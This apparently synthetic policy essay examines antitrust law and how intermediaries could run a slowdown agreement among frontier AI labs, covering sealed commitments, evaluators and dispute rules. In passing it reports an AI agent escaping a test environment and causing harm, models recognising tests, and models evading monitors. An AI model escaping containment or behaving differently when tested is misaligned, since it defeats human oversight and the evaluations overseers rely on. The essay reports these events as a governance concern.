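In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common third party, the hub. The spokes are the third party's separate dealings with each competitor. The arrangement also needs a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors themselves, and American courts have been willing to infer one.

In 1934 the manager of Interstate Circuit, a Texas cinema chain, sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked each distributor to stop cheaper cinemas from showing its best films for less than 25 cents or in double features. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, because each one knew that the others had received the same proposal and went along with it.

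Toys "R" Us acted more like a mediator. In the early 1990s it wanted toy makers to stop selling their popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. The makers didn't want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so Toys "R" Us went from one to another, passing on assurances that the others would join in. This solved something like an assurance game among the toy makers, at the expense of shoppers. An appeals court upheld the FTC's ruling against the retailer in 2000.

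Apple had a similar role in 2010, when it was preparing to sell e-books on the soon-to-launch iPad. Publishers hated Amazon's price of $9.99 for new titles, but none wanted to confront Amazon alone. Apple offered them contracts that let them set higher prices, and kept each informed about how many others had signed. Five of the six largest publishers signed, and prices rose. In 2015 an appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy, although it didn't compete with the publishers. Apple paid $450 million to settle related claims.

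These three intermediaries all stood to profit, but a European case shows that a hired helper can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, worked for makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives used in plastics. It organised their meetings, collected and circulated their sales figures, and offered to moderate when they quarrelled. The European Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009. AC-Treuhand argued that it couldn't have restricted competition in a market where it sold nothing, but in 2015 the EU Court of Justice upheld the fine, ruling that a firm can break the law by knowingly contributing to a cartel.

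Good intermediaries between AI companies also arrange meetings, pass on data and calm disputes. Their neutrality won't protect them if the agreement they support is illegal.

### Directors who sit on two boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, covers one kind of intermediary: a person who is a director or officer of two competing corporations. It forbids this arrangement unless the corporations are small or compete very little. A violation doesn't require proof that the person passed on any information. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board while the FTC was looking into the overlap between the two boards.

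The rule against competitors sharing a director excludes someone who might otherwise be well placed to build trust between two AI companies, since that person would know both managements and see both sets of plans. The agencies also apply the rule to an investor that puts different people on two competitors' boards to act for it.

But the text mentions only directors and officers, so it doesn't cover an evaluator with a badge at both companies or a non-voting board observer. Microsoft gave up an observer seat at OpenAI in 2024 while regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. Section 1 still applies to evaluators and observers if they help competitors reach an agreement.

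### From threat data to an agreed pause

AI companies' joint activities range from fairly safe to very risky. The ratings below are rough, since they rest on cases from other industries.

| Activity | Legal risk | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging threat data, such as jailbreaks | Low | Including prices, customers or product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning what a rival is about to launch |
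| Writing common safety standards | Moderate | Using the standard to keep smaller companies out |
| Sharing release dates | High | Doing it privately, among a few leading sellers |
| Agreeing to pause | Highest | Penalties for anyone who breaks the agreement |

Companies can break competition law by using a standards body against their rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with recruits who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producers could be liable. In an earlier case, a volunteer from a leading boiler-parts manufacturer helped the American Society of Mechanical Engineers interpret its safety code in a way that made a competitor's product look dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982, although it was a non-profit and its leaders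 hadn't approved the scheme. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same risk if engineers from three leading companies judged their rivals' models.

Sharing release dates is much riskier under competition law than sharing old statistics, because release dates reveal future plans. Under a health care policy that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023, competitors could normally share price and cost data if a third party collected it, the data was over three months old, and at least five competitors contributed. A list of upcoming launches would not have met the age requirement.

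### Could a pause be lawful?

Felstead compared four versions of a scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which companies stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities:

1. Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
2. The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court could easily treat this as a limit on output and condemn it without considering its purpose.
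3. Each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails the auditor's tests.
4. A law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't break competition law.

The version with a shared auditor matters most for intermediaries. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a contract with METR, and OpenAI's model fails. When METR reports the failure, Anthropic must stop work on its own model, even if that model passed every test. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would help persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but warns that the promises still work like a joint limit on output. The legal risk would probably be lower if each company promised to pause only when its own model failed, but each would then have less reassurance about its rivals.

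Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but that each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Companies defending a pause would also find it hard to win under the rule of reason. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The companies would therefore have to show that a pause improved competition, perhaps by making customers confident enough to buy AI products. They may not be able to rely on the much better reason for a pause, that it might prevent a catastrophe.

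However, courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to limits on output. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 for college football, because teams can't play at all without some common rules, though it still found the broadcasting restrictions illegal. Felstead suggests that a court might also be more lenient toward a monitored pause because most people at risk from advanced AI aren't customers. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has decided, and they could reasonably tell it not to sign.

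### Altman, Amodei and a lawsuit

Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption holds for sharing threat data and for most joint testing, but an agreement to limit the speed of progress fits Amodei's statement that some coordination would need government support.

Four consumers cite both statements in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. It also cites Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence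 that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake, but whether the fears are sincere would make little difference under the per se rule.

The plaintiffs can point to Interstate Circuit, where accepting a proposal made to everyone was enough to establish a conspiracy. But the film distributors in that case changed their contracts. Public agreement that an industry should slow down is weaker evidence, especially when the speakers disagree about how. The companies can also say that each made its own decision about safety. The plaintiffs would also have to show what customers lost, which is hard to estimate when the loss is improvements that never appeared. If a court decided that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers a dollar a month for six months, the damages would be $60 million, tripled to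 $180 million.

The White House's encouragement is unlikely to protect the companies. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme did not make it legal. But competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict them all. So the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took less legal risk than executives who arrange a pause among themselves.

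### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. ProMarket warned that a coalition formed to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for cyber defence could become a front for an illegal cartel. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both more safety rules and permission to agree limits on development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports the administration's view that the leading companies want protection from competitors.

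The sceptics' worry is reasonable, because an agreed pause could preserve the leading companies' position whatever their motives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation because the developers had already shown that they wouldn't put safety first on their own. These are good arguments against a broad exemption, but they are much weaker against letting companies exchange jailbreaks.

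### Routes to certainty

| Route | What it offers | Main gap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | Doesn't stop private lawsuits | Available, but often takes months |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single damages for ventures that notify the government | Excludes limits on output | In force |
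| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protection for sharing cyber threats and defences | Not written for other AI risks | Running on short extensions since its original term ended in 2025 |
| Guidelines on competitor collaboration | A general account of how the agencies judge joint work | Don't bind courts or private plaintiffs | Withdrawn in December 2024, with no replacement by mid-November 2026 |
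| Schiff-Banks bill | A defence for sharing AI risks and for agreed delays | Companies must prove their motives in court | Introduced in July 2026, not law by mid-November |

A business review letter suits an intermediary well because it concerns a specific plan. In 2014 the Justice Department used one to clear a platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give companies more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

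Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that months are too long to wait when engineers need to warn a rival today, and that the research statute suits formal ventures better than quick conversations. It also quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. So the Forum remained cautious despite its legal safeguards. Its members may also have had commercial reasons to say little, and antitrust risk is an easy excuse for not cooperating.

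Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the research statute to allow limits on output that address a specific danger, last for a fixed time and are subject to review. Congress could also extend the cybersecurity statute to AI risks. Neither change would be needed if the law required companies to stop at certain danger thresholds. Felstead considers such a requirement the cleanest solution but the least likely to be adopted soon.

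New guidelines would be quicker. The agencies asked for comments on 23 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those that asked them to cover AI safety. Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may favour new ones despite his doubts about an exemption. But guidelines only describe how the agencies see the law, so the consumers in *Buist* could still sue.

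The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, would go furthest. It covers agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, as well as the sharing of threat data that some coverage described. Companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the notice would stay secret.

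Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed through METR to hold back for 90 days any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. They would notify the Justice Department and begin. If a customer sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. An email from a sales director who welcomed the pause as a chance to catch up could seriously damage their case. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the pause if it was likely to increase overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

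These are real safeguards, but the secrecy would make it hard for customers to know there was anything to challenge. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. If Congress passes the exemption, it won't bind the European Commission, which could still investigate both a pause that affected customers in Europe and anyone who helped run it.

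## How could intermediaries support a safety agreement among AI companies?

If Congress passes the Schiff-Banks bill, rival AI companies could lawfully agree to slow down. They would still need someone to find out which companies are willing, check that they keep the agreement, and deal with any that don't.

The agreement might be a single promise. After training a model that advances the frontier, each company would wait 60 days before using it to help build a more capable one, as long as enough of its rivals did the same. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how long a company will wait alone and how much longer it might wait if its rivals had to wait too.

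### What the companies have offered

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

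Anthropic also wrote that companies would have to settle when a pause starts, when it ends and who judges disputes. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objected that Anthropic then answered none of these questions. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused Anthropic of promoting an option it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. A company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer if nobody can meet the condition. But an intermediary can test whether the company is sincere by asking it to sign an agreement.

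Anthropic has also moved away from the pause it described in June. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wants to slow it. A slowdown is therefore a more realistic goal than a pause.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead (quoted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival qualified. On 30 November 2026, it proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. It also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

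### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme is the most developed plan for a joint pause. Felstead describes how it works:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to make it safe.
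5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set beforehand.

A safety agreement among AI companies can rest on public pressure, a contract among the companies, separate contracts with a shared auditor, or a law. The shared auditor is an intermediary who runs the tests, so every company faces the same standard, and decides when a pause begins, so no company has to accuse a rival. But when the auditor tells Anthropic to pause because OpenAI's model failed a test, Anthropic learns what that model can do.

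A failed test has become a less reliable trigger since 2023, because models now often recognise tests and can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Many researchers are also more worried about the speed of progress than about any one ability. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Evaluators now work inside some of the companies, so they can check a promise about how staff use a model. The 60-day wait therefore starts when training ends, whether or not the model passes its tests.

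### From first contact to renewal

| Step | Who could do it | What they need to know | What they must not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | An unofficial convener, such as a university | Which wording each company would discuss | Release dates and training plans |
| Collecting offers | A keeper with no stake in AI, such as a law firm | How many rivals each company needs | What any company is training |
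| Deciding which models count | A government testing institute or standards body | Each model's score | How the company built it |
| Checking the wait | Embedded evaluators | Dates and records of computer use | The number each company gave the keeper |
| Settling disputes | An arbitrator from outside the industry | The evidence about the disputed use | Whether the agreement would survive the ruling |
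| Exit and renewal | The keeper | Each company's new number | Why a company is leaving |

First contact should be fairly easy because the chief executives know each other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that soon after Amodei's September essay, Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. A convener's job is to help lawyers and safety staff agree on those details, including what counts as a new frontier model.

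### Five sealed numbers

Suppose five companies each want to know whether enough rivals will join a safety agreement. Each privately tells an intermediary how many others must join before it will. A says 1, B and C say 2, D says 3, and E says 5.

The keeper starts by assuming that all five will join, so each would have four partners. E wants five, which is impossible with only four other companies, so she removes it. The remaining four would each have three partners, which is enough for all of them, so she stops. A, B, C and D will wait, though none would have done so alone. E may have been refusing politely, or holding out for a company that wasn't asked, such as a Chinese developer.

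Each company gives the intermediary a signed letter stating how many partners it needs, and the letter binds the company once enough others have signed. The intermediary then gives A, B, C and D one another's promises, without the numbers. If A's number became public, its rivals would know that it would accept a single partner, and could use this in the next negotiation. If no group had formed, the intermediary would tell the companies only that, but A would still learn that no other company was willing to join with one partner.

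The companies may choose different numbers because they disagree about the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two developers who always play safe can each expect to earn 59, while two who always cut corners can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Cutting corners together therefore earns more only if the risk of disaster is below about 13%. An executive who estimates the risk at 5% will be much harder to recruit than one who estimates it at 30%.

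A company that prefers to wait once enough others do gains nothing by lying about its number. A lower number may put it in a group too small for it, and a higher one may break up a group it wanted to join. Suppose B says 4 instead of 2. The keeper removes E and then B, which leaves D with only two partners, so D drops out. C then has only one partner and drops out too, which leaves A alone, and nobody waits.

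A company that would rather race while the others wait does have reasons to lie:

- D could say 5. A, B and C would still wait, because each would have two partners, and D could race ahead of them. To prevent this, a company could make its promise depend on particular rivals as well as on a number.
- E could say 4 without meaning to wait. All five would then be in the group on paper, and only checks could reveal that E was cheating.
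- Any company could try one number, see who joins, and ask for another round with a different number. To prevent this, the keeper should hold one round on a fixed date and refuse withdrawals.

The keeper could also lie, for instance by telling D that three others had signed when only two had. The signed promises prevent this, because she would have to forge the third.

### Which models count?

The companies need a common measure of what "advances the frontier". OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

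A testing institute could keep a secret collection of text and score every new model on it. The text must stay secret because a company could otherwise train its model on it. Different models divide text into different pieces, so the institute would also have to adjust the scores to make them comparable. A good score is a reasonable sign that a model could speed up research, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

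The institute could require the wait only for models that beat every other member's best model, which would let companies that are behind catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement in a model of two firms. The firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The race experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a reason not to hold back companies that are behind.

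But telling a company that its model needs a 60-day wait would also reveal that it is in the lead, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. A fixed score announced in advance gives away less, because the company learns only that it has passed a threshold that several rivals may also have passed. The institute would have to update the score regularly, because progress would soon make it meaningless.

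### Checking the wait

Evaluators inside each company would compare the date training ended with records of who used the model afterwards. The dates are easy to check, but the purpose of each use is harder to establish. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security work, as AI newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). If an engineer asked the new model to write faster software for monitoring AI agents, and a colleague used the same software to speed up training, the evaluator would have to decide whether this broke the promise. A sensible rule would let safety staff use the model but keep what it produces out of capability research until the wait ends.

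A company could also cheat in a data centre that the evaluators never see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways governments could check limits on research. It notes that controlling computing power isn't enough, because better data and algorithms also produce progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a cluster of AI chips has been doing, even when the two sides have no processor they both trust. The evidence is raw, so someone would still have to work out whether the activity was allowed.

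The evaluators shouldn't know the sealed numbers. In the example, if A, B or C left, D would no longer have enough partners and would leave too, and then the others wouldn't have enough either. Only D could leave without ending the agreement. An evaluator who knew this and caught B cheating would be tempted to say nothing to save the slowdown, like the mediator in Kydd's trust model who only wants a deal.

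### Reporting a breach

An evaluator will sometimes accuse an honest company. Suppose it reports monthly on each of the four companies, and 2% of its reports on honest companies wrongly claim a breach. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year's 48 reports is then 62% (1 − 0.98⁴⁸). If rivals resumed racing as soon as they heard an accusation, the agreement would probably collapse within a year even if every company kept it.

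An evaluator who suspects a breach should show the company her evidence and give it a few days to respond, while a second evaluator checks the same records. If the evaluators still believe there was a breach, they tell the other members which company broke the agreement and when, but not what it was building. The company then gets a short period to stop. Publishing the finding as well would make it harder for the members to conceal the breach.

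The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor channel for reporting promises broken under a safety agreement. Its members run it, and the categories in its *FMF Information Sharing* cover dangers such as flaws and attacks, not broken promises.

### Disputes and exit

Disputes must be settled quickly, because a ruling that takes two months will come after a 60-day wait has ended. The companies could choose a panel of arbitrators beforehand and require a decision within a week. The arbitrators should come from outside the industry and promise not to work for any of the companies for some years. They would see only the records about the disputed use.

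The companies must also agree in advance on how the slowdown ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a full pause between two countries and shows why it gets harder to sustain. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier. The other country has less time to notice and respond, and both must spend more on monitoring. Cooperation ends once the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from the pause.

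In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Cooperation can last 18.9 months. If both countries also do verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost instead makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures come from assumed payoffs and an imaginary scenario, so only the pattern is useful.

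When rivals are more evenly matched, the one behind catches up sooner. If the lagging country has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in Gan's main example. AI companies in the same country are often only a few months apart, so an agreement between them would probably need closer monitoring and a shorter term than that example.

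The agreement on a 60-day wait might last six months. Before it ended, each company would give the keeper a new number. Any company that wanted to leave would have to give a month's notice, so its rivals wouldn't first learn of its departure from a product launch. The companies could also agree to shorten the wait if evaluators found that monitoring had improved, and to lengthen it if models were evading their monitors.

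### One intermediary or several?

A single organisation could collect the companies' data, test their models, check their records and settle disputes. It would apply the same standard to every company, and fewer people would see each company's secrets. But it would also know everything a rival might want to steal, and nobody would be able to notice if a company gained control of the organisation.

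A second evaluator at each company would make cheating harder. Suppose one evaluator would catch half of all breaches. Two working independently would catch 75%, provided either can raise the alarm. In the earlier assurance game, a company starts with a 50% belief that its rival is keeping its promise. A clean report from one such evaluator raises this to 67%, just enough to make waiting worthwhile, and clean reports from two raise it to 80%.

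The gain from using two evaluators disappears if they make the same mistakes. Two groups that share funders, recruit from the same few companies and read the same files may miss the same breach. Each should choose its own samples, and one should sometimes repeat the other's checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Using several intermediaries increases the number of people who could leak information. A reasonable compromise would be to have two evaluators at each company, and to keep the keeper, the testing institute and the arbitrators separate from them and from each other. Each would then see only part of the information. This arrangement costs more, and there may not be enough qualified people yet.

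### Private bodies or government?

Amodei's November essay would give much of this work to government. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains the five principles that Amodei wants in law for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
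2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators must have employee-like access, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies must wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency can block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

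In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer rather than only slowing it down. Parekh thinks that the testing and threshold rules together come close to requiring a licence to train AI.

With such a law, American companies wouldn't need sealed numbers, because all would have to wait. Evaluators could stay even after an unwelcome report, and a company that cheated would face a regulator. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

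OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits, under which companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The plan relies on intermediaries to check this, but nobody has chosen them yet, and OpenAI didn't say where the first threshold should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

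Private intermediaries could start sooner than a government regulator. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need the signature of a president who preferred a voluntary accord. Companies may also be more honest with a private intermediary, since a company that tells a regulator it would join only with five partners might expect the regulator to force it to join. But only a government can compel unwilling companies to take part. The best arrangement might be a private agreement whose definitions and records a regulator could later take over.

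Waiting for that is risky. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies will probably become more powerful and lobby against restraint. They could use a voluntary agreement to argue that no law is needed. The agreement's members could reduce this risk by publicly supporting a law when they sign, and by letting the agreement expire if they withdraw that support.

### Developers who don't join

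Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could keep going while the members waited. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that trained two frontier models a year would wait about four months each year, which at worst would use up a six-month lead in 18 months.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because engineers would continue their research with older models during the wait. Developers who are behind also get some of their progress from the leaders. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops completely. The 81% comes from Gan's assumptions about the two countries, not from measurement. If Chinese developers rely less on American work than this, they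 would catch up sooner. In his model, some domestic limits can also raise the total risk of catastrophe by letting a less careful rival catch up.

The exit rules could therefore let members shorten or end the wait if an outsider came within an agreed distance of them. The testing institute can score an open-weight model on its secret text without anyone's permission. It couldn't do this for an unreleased Chinese model, so the members would have to rely on government intelligence or an agreement with China.

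This makes a short wait acceptable, but not a long one. *The Closing Window* argues that restraint must be global and verifiable, because dangerous AI built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that joined later also couldn't undo the release of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Intermediaries who can't punish anyone

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even reliably detecting cheating wouldn't help, because nobody could force a large country back into a pause. This is a strong objection to a global pause but a weaker one to an agreement among American companies, because courts can fine them.

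Some agreements also need little punishment to hold. In an assurance game, the prospect that rivals will resume the race is enough to deter cheating. That prospect may not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and resuming the race also hurts the companies that complied.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, studies a go-between who arranges deals in which companies share data and computing power, and charges a fee that pays for safety research. If companies go around her to avoid the fee, her only punishment is to exclude them from future deals. Suppose access to her deals is worth $9 million a quarter to a company, and the company values a benefit next quarter at 90% of the same benefit now. Losing all future benefits would then cost it 9 × 0.9/0.1 = $81 million, so it would not risk exclusion to save a fee of $1 million.

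A company might well risk exclusion to break a slowdown if a head start were worth $200 million. The companies could add to the punishment by leaving deposits with the keeper. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, a company that cheats would lose its membership and deposit half the time, so the deposit would have to be at least $319 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch 75%, about $186 million is enough, so better checking can partly replace harsher punishment. Under present law, however, a penalty for breaking the agreement would increase the antitrust risk.

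Kapelko warns that sharing resources can speed up the race, and that safety research can make models more capable. An intermediary should therefore be careful about offering companies shared data or computing power as a reward for joining an agreement.

### When "no breach" is misleading

Suppose each of the four companies has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, and evaluators catch half of all breaches. If a company gets a clean report, the chance that it kept its promise rises to about 95% (0.9/0.95). But if all four get clean reports, the chance that all four kept their promises is only about 81%. The public might hear that every company had passed when there was still about a one-in-five chance that at least one was cheating.

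A report that wrongly says a company is complying could do more harm than no report. A careful company might keep waiting while a rival moved ahead, and legislators might decide that the industry had solved the problem. Evaluators should therefore report how much of a company's computing power they could inspect and which requests it refused. They should also be able to report that they can't tell whether a company is complying, and the agreement should treat two such findings in a row as a breach. Otherwise a company could hide cheating by withholding its records.
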